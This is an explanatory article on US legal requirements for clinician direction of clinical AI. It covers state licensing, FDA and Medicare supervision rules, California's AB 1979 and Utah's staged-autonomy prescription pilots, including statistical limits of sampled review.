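# Legal standards of human direction for AI-assisted clinical decisions

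## Where the requirement of human direction comes from

In the United States, a licensed clinician must decide or govern most clinical acts, such as making a diagnosis, ordering a test, prescribing a drug or operating. "Human direction" is a convenient name for that requirement when the work involves clinical AI, meaning software that uses artificial intelligence to inform, make or carry out decisions about a patient's care. No single legal test goes by that name. The requirement appears in different words in four bodies of law: the state statutes that license doctors, the federal rules on medical devices, the payment conditions of Medicare (the federal insurance programme, mainly for people over 65), and the malpractice law under which injured patients sue.

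Legislators and agencies wrote most of these words with people such as doctors, nurses, technicians and impostors in mind. Martin notes in *Licensure and Regulatory Implications in the Face of the AI Revolution* that states have regulated medicine through practice acts since the colonial era, and the drafters did not foresee AI. How much a clinician must do when software does part of the work therefore depends largely on how far the old wording can be read to cover software, which varies from one provision to another.

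### Licensing law

Each state defines the practice of medicine and makes it an offence to practise without a licence. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 2052* gives California's version, which covers anyone who "diagnoses, treats, operates for, or prescribes for" a physical or mental condition without a valid certificate. The penalty is a fine of up to $10,000, imprisonment, or both, and anyone who aids or abets the offence faces the same penalty.

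Prosecutors bring the criminal cases, but the state medical board, which licenses and disciplines doctors, is the more important enforcer day to day. Boards also explain what the statute means in practice. The Medical Board of California's *Information Pertaining to the Practice of Medicine* lists decisions that amount to unlicensed practice if a lay person makes them: which diagnostic tests suit a condition, whether a patient needs a referral, and what the patient's overall care should be. A doctor cannot delegate these decisions to an unlicensed person. The board aimed the list at management companies that steer the doctors they work with, and based it on a statute denying professional powers to "corporations and other artificial entities". A company selling automated diagnosis would have trouble avoiding these restrictions, although they were not written with software in mind. The board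 also wants a physician to approve the medical equipment a practice uses, which presumably includes diagnostic software.

Whether a program could itself commit the offence is less clear, since the California statute punishes a "person". Some regulators nonetheless think that software which determines medical necessity on its own could be practising without a licence, according to the law firm Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025). Legislatures have begun to write requirements for human involvement into law. According to the health policy organisation KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public Trust* (2026), at least five states restricted AI in mental health care in 2026, generally by reserving therapy for licensed humans, and California required health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when they use clinical AI.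 In October the Federation of State Medical Boards convened a group to draft recommendations on systems that diagnose or prescribe with little or no direct physician supervision. The recommendations will not be binding, but medical boards may well adopt them.

### Device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In device law, the requirement of human direction comes from an exemption to the rule that a device must ordinarily come with "adequate directions for use". The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.5 Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions that let a layman use the device safely for its purpose. Some devices are safe only under the supervision of a "practitioner licensed by law to direct the use" of the device, so nobody can write such directions for them. *§ 801.109 Prescription devices* (2024)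 exempts these devices.

Under the exemption, the seller may supply the device only to such a practitioner or on the practitioner's order. The label must carry "Rx only" or an equivalent caution, and the labelling must give practitioners the information they need to use the device safely, including its indications, hazards and contraindications. The FDA enforces these conditions against the companies that make and distribute devices.

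"Licensed by law" here means state law, so the FDA leaves it to the states to decide who may direct. And although the safety of a prescription device depends, by definition, on supervision, the conditions concern possession, sale and labelling. None of them fixes how closely the practitioner must watch the device once it has arrived, or whether the practitioner must look at each result. Someone reading "direct the use" as a demand for a doctor at the controls is reading in more than the text contains. (Separate FDA criteria settle which decision-support software counts as a device in the first place.)

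### Payment rules

The most exact definitions of supervision come from Medicare. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, enforces them by withholding money. The main text is the eCFR's *§ 410.32 Diagnostic x-ray tests, diagnostic laboratory tests, and other diagnostic tests*, and it puts a clinician at two points. The physician who is treating the patient, and who will use the result, must order the test. Then, for most tests other than laboratory work, a physician or another authorised practitioner must supervise while someone performs it, at one of three levels:

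- **General supervision.** The test takes place under the physician's "overall direction and control", but the physician need not be there. Training the staff who perform it and maintaining the equipment remain the physician's continuing responsibility.
- **Direct supervision.** The physician must be in the office suite and "immediately available" to help throughout, though not in the room.
- **Personal supervision.** The physician must be in the room during the procedure.

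Medicare will not pay for a test done without the required level of supervision, because it considers such a test "not reasonable and necessary". The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) requires at least general supervision for tests, and the same wording about overall direction and control applies to treatment in hospital outpatient departments.

The middle level has changed recently. During the COVID-19 pandemic, CMS let supervisors count as present by video, and it then kept extending the exception. *CMS makes permanent virtual direct supervision for diagnostic tests* (2025), by the law firm Reed Smith, reports that a final rule of 31 October 2025 made the exception permanent from 1 January 2026. The link must carry live sound and picture, so a telephone call does not count. According to the law firm Venable (2026), a physician must still be physically on site for procedures that Medicare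 codes 010 or 090, which are operations whose single fee also covers ten or ninety days of follow-up. According to CMS's *Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Final Rule Summary* (2025), a teaching physician may supervise a resident by video only when the visit itself is virtual, with patient, resident and teacher in three separate places.

So "immediately available" can now mean reachable on a screen. But CMS has also grown more suspicious of doctors who put their names on services that others run. In November 2026 it tightened its rules on remote monitoring, in which staff, under a practitioner's general supervision, follow readings that patients' devices send from home. According to the National Law Review's *CMS Finalizes Remote Monitoring Guardrails for 2027* (2026), from 2029 Medicare will pay for this monitoring only when the staff are direct employees of the practitioner or the practice.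 Until then practices may still use contractors, but CMS warned that the billing practitioner must stay meaningfully involved and that nobody should bill for services without practitioner oversight.

### Malpractice law

Patients enforce this body of law by suing, mostly in state courts. A patient has to show that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (what a reasonably careful clinician would have done) and caused an injury as a result. A court decides how much supervision was required only afterwards, on the facts of one patient's case and usually with the help of expert witnesses. The duty falls on hospital systems as well as doctors, and Martin holds that both must make sure their use of AI does not lead them to breach it.

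Malpractice law also affects licensing. A California doctor without liability insurance must report every malpractice judgment and any settlement above $30,000 to the Medical Board of California.

Complying with one body of law does not guarantee compliance with another. A doctor who supervises a scan by video from another town may meet all of Medicare's supervision requirements and still lose a malpractice lawsuit if a careful doctor would have been in the building for that patient.

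### Delegation and standing orders

Doctors may still delegate, which means lawfully assigning a task to someone else while remaining answerable for it. The Texas Legislature's *Occupations Code* sets out the rule unusually clearly. Physicians may hand over a medical act if a "reasonable and prudent physician" would consider that sound, and if the person who takes it on has the right qualifications and training and works under their supervision. The delegating physician must believe that the person can perform the act safely, and "remains responsible" for it. The person who performs the act is not practising medicine without a licence unless they know that the delegation breaks the law. A Texas Medical Board rule, the Texas Administrative Code's *22 Tex. Admin. Code § 193.5* (2013), made delegating physicians responsible "to the Board and to their patients", meaning through both licensing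 and malpractice.

Legislators choose whether physicians are answerable for the acts they delegate, and they can remove that liability. Texas lets a physician authorise a midwife to put protective drops in newborns' eyes, and the physician is not liable for what the midwife does under that order if the midwife first showed proof of a licence. Legislators wanted the drops given widely and evidently thought that liability would deter physicians.

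Supervision of a delegate can also be quite loose. A Texas physician may delegate prescribing to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, normally up to seven of them, under a written agreement. The agreement must identify the types of drug they may or may not prescribe, but it need not set out the steps to take for each condition. It must also provide for monthly meetings and for the physician to review some patient charts, in a number the parties choose, after the delegates have made their decisions.

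A standing order goes further by letting others treat any patient who meets conditions that a clinician has set in writing in advance. Vaccination is a common example. In New York, a registered nurse may normally give a drug only on an order for a specific patient, from a practitioner who has examined that patient. Nurses gave vaccinations anyway, but their authority to do so was unclear until the legislature passed a law to settle the matter, according to the New York State Education Department's *Administration of Immunizations and Anaphylactic Agents by Registered Professional Nurses* (2001). The current requirements are in the department's *Non-Patient Specific Orders and Protocols* (2024).

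Suppose a physician signs an order in September for a flu clinic at a college. The order specifies the vaccine, the dose and how to give it, the order's start and end dates, the group it covers (students at that college) and the nurses who may act on it. An accompanying protocol sets out who is eligible, who must not have the vaccine, and how to handle consent, records and follow-up. When a student comes in that October, the nurse hands over the federal information sheet on the vaccine, goes through the screening criteria, obtains consent, gives the injection, signs a certificate and records the manufacturer and lot number. If the student reports a listed contraindication, the nurse records it and does not give the vaccine. Another order, already in place, covers treatment for a severe allergic reaction. The physician "is not required to examine, or have a treatment relationship with" any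 of these students, and may never learn their names.

The physician still directed the vaccination in a meaningful sense, having made every medical choice weeks earlier for a class of people. The nurse judged only whether this student belonged to that class. US law thus already accepts direction given in advance and in general terms, and has done so for long enough that flu clinics are uncontroversial.

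The same New York guidance limits this acceptance. A physician may order screening for syphilis, gonorrhoea or chlamydia for a whole group. But when a result suggests infection, the nurse must get an order for that patient from a physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant before disclosing the result, and only such a practitioner may diagnose or choose the treatment. Similarly, the Texas board's 2013 rule put doctors' licences at risk if they signed standing orders that handed over "independent medical judgment". Under these rules, a doctor can decide in advance whatever follows from set criteria, but must return to decide anything else.

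### Three arrangements

These rules leave room for three arrangements between a clinician and whoever, or whatever, does the work.

In per-case review, a clinician approves each case before anything reaches the patient. Its traditional form is a clinician's order for a named patient. Some legislatures now expressly require per-case review where AI is involved. Cooley counted six states that, by mid-2025, barred insurers from letting software refuse a treatment request before a qualified clinician had reviewed it. Most of these laws still let insurers use AI to speed up approvals.

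In the second arrangement, live oversight, work proceeds without prior approval while a clinician watches and can intervene. The closest legal category is direct supervision, but the match is imperfect because Medicare defines its supervision levels by where the physician is. A physician down the corridor or on a video link is available to step in but need not have looked at anything.

The remaining arrangement is rule-setting, in which a clinician only decides the conditions under which the work happens. Standing orders and much of general supervision fall into this category.

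For a program that reads chest X-rays, per-case review means that a radiologist signs every report. Under live oversight, the program sends out reports as it produces them, while a radiologist monitors them and can stop or correct any of them. Under rule-setting, a doctor chooses which patients' X-rays the program may read and what happens after each kind of result, but sees none of the images.

The flu clinic is the obvious precedent for that last version, though not an exact one. The college physician signed a protocol with criteria that anyone can read, and a licensed nurse, who answers to her own board, applied them. A doctor who writes a standing order for a trained model has not written the criteria it uses to read an image and usually cannot inspect them, and the model holds no licence that a board could revoke. The Texas statute also allows delegation only to a "person", and software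 is not a person on any ordinary reading. A doctor there would do better to call the program a tool, but would then have to explain in what sense the doctor was using it.

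## The case for a clinician deciding every case

Many nurses and doctors want a licensed clinician to decide each patient's case, with software helping at most. They think standing orders, which let a physician direct the vaccination of people at a flu clinic without ever meeting them, are the wrong model for clinical AI.

Nurses' unions have pressed this view hardest. The California Nurses Association, which has more than 100,000 members, sponsored Assembly Bill 1979 (AB 1979). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The consumer group Public Citizen takes a similar position, and the House of Delegates, which sets policy for the American Medical Association (AMA), adopted a policy on physician oversight of AI in June 2026. Groups that agree on the principle have still disagreed on the wording. California's medical association opposed AB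 1979 for months, and legislators rewrote the bill's central sentence at least four times before they passed it.

### Why the licence matters

The union's main argument concerns accountability. California Nurses Association's *A.B. 1979* (2026), a fact sheet for legislators, points out that AI systems hold no licences and that no board can discipline them. A nurse who misjudges a patient's condition may have to explain to her board what she saw and why she acted as she did, and the board can revoke her licence. The FDA can act against a faulty device, but it judges the product and may not address what happened to a particular patient.

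The union also worries about employers' financial incentives. Its fact sheet cites AI "agents" that Nvidia and Hippocratic AI promoted, at $9 an hour, as replacements for registered nurses. An employer that saves money by replacing nurses with AI has a reason to keep a nurse nominally in charge while leaving her little time to disagree with the software.

For this reason the union wants a "human in command", a clinician who remains the actual decision maker, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026). It rejects the "human-in-the-loop" model, in which AI makes the substantive decision and the clinician supervises or signs off. The union's demand is stricter than per-case review, because a radiologist who reads and signs AI-drafted reports has reviewed every case but may not have made the decision in any of them.

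Assembly member Mia Bonta, who wrote the bill, supported it by citing a 2023 experiment in which advice from a systematically biased AI model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 62%. The experiment is odd evidence for a bill about keeping clinicians involved, since the clinicians in it were involved and did worse. It supports the union's distinction between commanding and signing off, but mainly if clinicians reach a view before seeing the software's answer. No draft of AB 1979 that allowed such software required them to work in that order.

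The accountability argument is also too weak to show that a clinician must decide every case. It shows that some person must be answerable for the software, and a doctor who sets the rules in advance could be that person. The physician who signed the flu order, for example, has a licence too, and her board can discipline her for a careless protocol. The argument needs the further premises that a licence certifies judgment about a particular patient, and that nobody can exercise such judgment in advance.

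Existing law gives this addition some support. New York, for example, requires a nurse to have an individual order once a screening test suggests infection. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) notes that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine, and that a physician must conduct an appropriate examination before prescribing. But it adds that physicians may use AI tools, and need not see a patient in person or in real time before diagnosing, if the standard of care allows it. Before AB 1979, then, California required a person's judgment but set fairly loose rules for how the person reached it.

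### How the wording changed

Bonta introduced the bill in February 2026 as a placeholder. Every substantive version placed its duties on health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices, but those duties changed a great deal.

| Version (2026) | Central wording | What it regulates |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | No AI for "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment" | Whether the institution may have the tool |
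| 9 April | No AI "to replace the use of professional judgment" | What the institution uses the tool for, or perhaps what happens when it does |
| 23 April | "Ensure that no clinical decision is based solely on the output" of the software, and that a professional "exercises independent professional judgment" when approving it | The clinician's act |
| 2 July, and as signed | "Take reasonable steps to ensure" that a professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment"; no AI to "independently perform" a licensed function | The clinician's freedom, and the software's act |

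The most important edit came in June, when legislators replaced "exercises" with "retains the ability to exercise", according to the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). Under the new wording, a hospital only has to make sure that its nurses can use their judgment, whereas before it had to make sure that they did.

### One alert under each draft

Suppose software on a surgical ward uses each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory results to predict who is getting worse. One night it issues an alert recommending that staff check one patient every hour instead of every four. The nurse taps "accept" without visiting the bedside or opening the chart. The patient is bleeding internally and needs a surgeon at once, as the nurse would easily have seen by looking at him.

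The March draft listed assessment of a patient's condition among the activities that require professional judgment, so the hospital would have broken the law by using AI for it, however careful its nurses were.

The April 9 draft is harder to apply. For this patient, the software plainly replaced the nurse's judgment, but the hospital would argue that it had installed the alert to prompt nurses and that one nurse's lapse did not make the alert a replacement for them. The words "to replace" can describe either a purpose or a result, and the outcome would depend on which meaning a court chose. The draft also did not define professional judgment. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists, criticised this omission in its *Bill Analysis* (2026) because it feared that practitioners unsure of the term's meaning would avoid legitimate uses of AI.

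The April 23 draft covers the nurse's conduct almost exactly. Under the draft, assessing a patient was a clinical decision. The nurse based hers only on the alert, and the hospital had failed to "ensure" otherwise. The Medical Board of California read the draft as allowing civil penalties for unfair competition of up to $2,500 per violation, in addition to any action by the hospital's own regulator.

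Even here, "solely" is a weak standard. If the nurse had glanced at the patient through the doorway, the hospital could have said that the decision rested on both the alert and the glance. A glance would not have satisfied the companion duty to ensure that she exercised independent judgment, which would also have required someone to find out what she was thinking.

The hospital probably complied with the signed text. The nurse could have opened the chart, gone to the bedside or dismissed the alert. She had the ability to exercise judgment but did not use it. If the hospital took reasonable steps to preserve that ability, her lapse is not a violation by the hospital.

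The nurse's lawyer, or the patient's, would cite the ban on AI that "independently" performs a licensed function, and argue that the software carried out the entire assessment and that a tap on a screen added nothing. That argument is reasonable, since the statute does not define "independently" and no court has yet done so. But a court that consulted the drafting history would find that legislators had deleted the clause describing what this nurse did, so the hospital would have the stronger argument.

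Small changes to the facts would change the answer:

- If the hospital disciplined nurses for dismissing alerts, or gave them so many patients that nobody could check one, the nurse's ability to use her judgment would exist only on paper. The hospital would then have trouble showing reasonable steps. (A companion bill, AB 2575, would have protected clinicians who override software, but Newsom vetoed it.)
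- If the alert went to an unlicensed aide and told the aide how to assess the patient, the hospital would be in breach, because the signed text forbids using AI to direct unlicensed staff in licensed clinical functions. Every substantive draft contained some form of this ban.
- If the software ordered a blood test itself, with no clinician involved, it would probably have performed a licensed function independently.

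The nurse's own board can still discipline her, and the patient can still sue over care that fell below the standard. Licensing and malpractice law still govern the clinician's act, as they did before AB 1979, while the new duty about judgment governs how an institution treats its clinicians.

The ban on independent performance avoids the question of whether a program can be a "person" who practises without a licence, because the violator is the hospital or clinic that deploys the program.

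### What the hospitals and doctors won

The California Medical Association objected that the bill would effectively ban AI from patient assessment, care coordination and documentation, even where a physician directly supervised its use. This was a fair reading of the March text. The association and a coalition of hospitals, health plans and technology companies still opposed the bill after the word "replace" was added. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026), the coalition called the new word so vague that it still amounted to a ban. The committee responded by drafting the "based solely" version.

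That did not satisfy the hospitals either. Writing in *CHA Position* for the California Hospital Association and its nearly 400 hospitals and health systems, Farouk (2026) made two objections that bear directly on the alert. First, the definitions were so broad that they would cover a deterioration score, a medication recommendation or a discharge summary drafted by software. Second, the duty to "ensure" independent judgment fell on the hospital, although only the individual practitioner can exercise that judgment. Farouk called the duty "structurally unenforceable".

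This objection goes too far. Employers routinely answer for what their employees do, including mistakes no employer could have prevented, and malpractice law would hardly function otherwise. A better version of the objection is that a hospital can observe clicks but not judgment. A hospital facing penalties under the April 23 draft might well have added a box for nurses to tick, stating that they had used their independent judgment, and it is hard to see how that would have helped the man on the surgical ward.

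The amendments met most of these complaints. They replaced a guarantee with "reasonable steps", and the duty now covers things a hospital can supply: time, access to information and permission to disagree. Legislators dropped the list of clinical decisions and excluded systems for booking appointments and taking payments. A deterioration score is still clinical decision support under the signed definition, which covers any AI "prediction" that aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, but the resulting obligations are much lighter. Legislators did not act on one complaint from device makers, that the section has no exception for AI-enabled devices the FDA already regulates.

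Hospitals' biggest gain was on enforcement. The July draft, which the California Board of Behavioral Sciences reprinted, still tied violations to the penalties for licensed facilities and clinics, but the signed version does not. It gives the medical boards jurisdiction over physicians who violate it, and lets licensing boards seek an injunction where a violation amounts to unlicensed practice. If a hospital's only violation is failing to protect its nurses' judgment, the section names no penalty. Other laws may provide one, since California's Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice and the section preserves the other remedies of licensing boards and enforcement agencies.

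The hospital and medical associations ended up neutral on AB 1979. National Nurses United's press release, *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, described the bill as ensuring that health care entities cannot use AI to replace clinical judgment. That description fits the April 9 draft better than the version that passed.

It is unclear what the signed law forbids in practice. A Mercury News story, retold in World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策*, reported that neither Bonta's spokesman nor the union's could name an AI use in California hospitals or clinics today that the law would ban. The health system Kaiser Permanente might provide an early test. In July another union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, complained to state and federal authorities that Kaiser used an algorithm to recommend levels of care to people seeking mental health treatment, without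 a licensed clinician overseeing it. Kaiser did not answer questions about the complaint, but said that its clinicians, not its technology, make care decisions. If the union is right, the law's ban on independent performance by AI seems to apply.

### Therapy

Laws on psychotherapy come closest to what the nurses wanted. Illinois and Nevada passed laws on AI in therapy in 2025, before the five or more states that KFF counted in 2026.

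Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not allow AI to "make independent therapeutic decisions", communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. Professionals may use AI for administrative work, but may use it to draft recommendations and treatment plans only if they review and approve them. The state can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada's law likewise bars companies from claiming that their AI can provide professional mental health care, and clinicians from using AI to deliver such care directly.

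These rules govern acts, so an Illinois therapist who lets software talk to clients breaks the law even if she is free to step into the conversation and reads every transcript the next morning.

There is a reason to regulate AI more strictly in therapy than on a hospital ward. A deterioration alert reaches a nurse before it affects the patient, so the nurse has a chance to exercise judgment, whether or not they take it. In therapy the conversation is the treatment, and the client has already received a chatbot's reply by the time a clinician reads it. A clinician cannot decide every case without approving each message before it is sent, so a legislature committed to that principle more or less has to keep chatbots out of therapy.

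The Assembly Committee on Health described mixed evidence on whether patients benefit from such a rule. Stanford researchers told therapy chatbots that they had lost a job and then asked which New York bridges were taller than 25 metres. One chatbot offered sympathy and gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers, missing the suggestion of suicide. But in a clinical trial at Dartmouth, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot saw their symptoms fall by 51% on average. Illinois's rule applies equally to both products, since it depends on who conducts the therapy and not on how well the therapy works.

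Someone who holds the nurses' view can accept this, because on that view a good result does not make an unlicensed practitioner acceptable. The people who lose out are those who cannot find or afford a therapist, and who may turn to a general-purpose chatbot instead. Illinois's ban applies to those who offer "therapy", so a company that never uses the word may escape it. The law could discourage products that are presented as treatment, and are therefore more likely to be tested as treatment, while people keep confiding in chatbots that are not.

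California considered a similar bill, SB 903, in the same session as AB 1979. It would have barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions, generating diagnoses and assessing how urgent a client's symptoms were. Software could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but interpreting the score would have required professional judgment, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Newsom vetoed SB 903 on the day he signed AB 1979. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he praised the vetoed bill's aims and urged legislators to return to the subject.

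Neither AB 1979 nor the Illinois act lets a developer qualify for looser rules by showing that its system works. Utah's pilots are roughly meant to allow this.

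## The case for supervision that loosens as evidence accumulates

Some physicians, lawyers and state officials want clinical AI to be supervised the way hospitals supervise doctors in training. A supervisor checks almost everything a new doctor does. Once she has put in enough catheters without trouble, the supervisor lets her do them alone and hears about them afterwards, but still comes in for anything harder. Similarly, a clinician would review every case while the software is new, and a regulator or hospital would relax the review, task by task, as records of good performance built up.

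The nurses' union in California would presumably reject staged supervision however good the records were, since the software would still hold no licence. Supporters see per-case review largely as a way to find out whether the software works, so they consider it a poor use of scarce doctors once the answer is clear. Doctors are scarce in Utah, the state that has gone furthest with the idea. According to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026), an executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital system there, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

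### Authority for one function at a time

On 13 October 2026 the AMA released a framework for "agentic" AI, meaning software that carries out clinical functions itself. Kallur, who summarised it for the National Law Review, quotes its central principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, a hospital or practice first names the function, the patients and the setting. It then asks what evidence shows that the software can do the job and what happens if it fails, and sets the software's permitted actions and the oversight accordingly. It reviews these decisions as results come in. Responsibility for harm depends on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent them.

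The framework is not binding, and the principle leaves open how much evidence is enough for each function. The AMA itself has been wary of some answers to that question. KSL, carrying an Associated Press report from July 2026, quotes its warning that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes".

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, and three colleagues offered a more detailed scheme in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. As the university's health economics institute, Penn LDI, summarises it, a developer would first pass technical tests for each competence it claims, and then put the software through a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. Approval would list the functions the software may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy in each. The same model might interpret one kind of scan with little oversight while a clinician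 approved all its treatment advice. Hospitals could allow less than the approval permits, and could switch the software off if its results fell below their thresholds. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for restricted or higher-risk functions, and the developer would become liable as autonomy increased. (All this is part of a larger proposal to license the software.)

The shift in liability is attractive because it addresses the union's complaint that a nurse ends up answering for a decision the software made. She would no longer be liable for a decision from roughly the point where she stopped making it herself.

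Google researchers have tested something like the first stage of such a residency. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE. It interviews the patient by text but gives no advice about that patient's case. It then sends a summary, possible diagnoses and a proposed plan to a primary care physician, who edits them and authorises what the patient will be told. The physician can do this hours later.

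A randomised, blinded experiment compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with a group of primary care physicians, across 60 scenarios with simulated patients. None of them could give advice, and a physician oversaw each case afterwards. g-AMIE did better than both groups at taking the history, summarising the case and proposing diagnoses and plans. Overseeing it also led to better decisions, and took less of a physician's time than full consultations had in earlier work. The researchers cautioned that the experiment probably underestimated the clinicians, who do not normally interview people without being able to advise them. Because a physician authorised the advice in every case, the experiment tested only close supervision and does not show when it could be relaxed.

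### Doctronic's agreement

Utah has tried to write this gradual loosening of supervision into contracts. In 2024 its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs a regulatory sandbox. The state suspends enforcement of named rules so that a company can test a product under agreed conditions. For medical products, the Division of Professional Licensing must also sign the contract.

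The first clinical agreement, signed in October 2025, was with Doctronic, a company that combines a medical chatbot with a telehealth practice. Its software renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

A patient opens an account, proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds pharmacy dispensing records. It asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. If all is well, it approves a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise, it refers the patient to a Doctronic physician. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* put the price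 at $4 a renewal in January.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The Division of Professional Licensing promised three main things:

- It will not act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the software authorises a renewal.
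- It will not enforce parts of the state's telehealth law, including the duty to give patients their medical records.
- It will not discipline a clinician for unprofessional conduct "solely by being the named prescriber" on these renewals, provided the clinician has no direct contact with the patient or with other providers.

The agreement leaves everything else in force, including federal law, privacy law and the patient's right to sue. Its promises bind no agency except the Division and lapse if Doctronic breaks the terms. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

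The third promise has had too little attention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures patients in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that licensed professionals are responsible for what each tool does, and that the licensing standards for them "are untouched". Even if the standards haven't changed, the body that enforces them has agreed, in Doctronic's case, not to enforce them against the physician whose name is on the prescription.

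Supervision loosens in three phases. In the original text, physicians approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterward. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The office has since made the first phase stricter. Each medication group must now have 250 prescriptions go through before it can advance, and even then the office must approve the move.

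Doctronic's progress has been slow. Physicians were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, although the company expected to move past this stage soon. The agreement's twelve-month term ended in October, and the office treats any continuation as a new decision.

### The other pilots

The office signed a similar agreement in March 2026 with Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes a narrow list of drugs and tightly staged review. On 5 October the office announced three more agreements, with August AI, Expect Fitness and Nolla Health. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state wants to test whether the technology can expand access without replacing human medical judgment.

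| Company | What the software does | Review at first | Review later | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs | Physician approves each renewal | All reviewed afterwards, then a 5–10% sample | First phase, July 2026 |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | Physician approves each renewal | Software sends renewals directly | First phase on signing, March 2026 |
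| August AI | Renews maintenance drugs for stable adults | Prescriber approves each renewal | Review afterwards | Approved October 2026, to start in first phase |
| Expect Fitness | Assigns diagnosis codes and drafts pelvic floor exercise plans | Physical therapist reviews plans | Lighter review | Approved October 2026, to start in first phase |
| Nolla Health | Assesses acne and prescribes creams and gels | Two physicians approve each prescription | Weekly review afterwards, then a monthly sample of at least 10% | Approved October 2026, to start in first phase |

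The last two go well beyond renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Expect Fitness turns a patient's questionnaire answers into formal diagnosis codes and uses those codes to draft exercises. Nolla's software scores photographs of the patient's face and can issue a first prescription. The Division waived parts of several licensing laws for Expect Fitness, including the physical therapy, medical practice and pharmacy acts, along with telehealth law.

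Nolla's agreement best fits the trainee model because it sets numerical requirements for each promotion. The software must refuse or refer any patient who meets a "hard stop", such as pregnancy, severe acne or being under 18. To move from approval in advance to review afterwards, it must have agreed with the physicians at least 95% of the time and missed no hard stops. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the event pauses the autonomous pathway and restores full physician review. The software can therefore lose its independence, which is the "maintained" half of the AMA's principle.

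### How much the numbers can show

Suppose physicians check 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1.2%, because software with that error rate would get through 250 cases without a mistake about one time in twenty. At a 1.2% error rate, 10,000 renewals would contain 120 errors. If the next 1,000 patients' renewals also had no errors, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, but by then physicians would be finding errors after the patient had the drug.

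Counting renewals by medication group helps, since 250 statin renewals are poor evidence about blood thinners, but it helps less if the groups are broad. Doctronic's drug list puts statins in the same cardiovascular class as furosemide, a diuretic that can upset the body's salt balance, so 250 renewals in that class could include very few for furosemide.

Meeting Nolla's thresholds would give less assurance than it seems to. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* puts the first stage at 100 patients, although the state refers to "hundreds of cases" before a pilot can advance. If the software agreed with physicians in 95 of 100 cases, it might agree only about 90% of the time in the long run. The strength of the hard-stop test depends on how many patients should trigger a hard stop. If ten should and the software caught all ten, it might still miss about a quarter of such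 patients in the long run.

Sampling has a different weakness in that it can miss rare harms. If 10 of 10,000 renewals are harmful and physicians review a random 10%, they have about a 65% chance of seeing even one of the harmful renewals. With a 5% sample, which Doctronic's last phase allows, the chance is about 40%. Physicians would have to review roughly a quarter of all renewals to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and then they would have to recognise it. Sampling is good at detecting a fall in general quality, but for rare harms Utah is relying on patients and pharmacists to complain. A patient who goes to the emergency department with a bleeding ulcer may never connect it with the refill.

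These calculations can be compared with the state's figures for Doctronic's first five months, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

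Out of every 1,000 requests, the software would have renewed about 65 that a physician wanted to look into further. Under the last phase, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy, and the monthly sample would have picked up between three and seven of them. Doctronic would also have failed Nolla's 95% test if that test had applied. The published Doctronic agreement lists agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no required rate.

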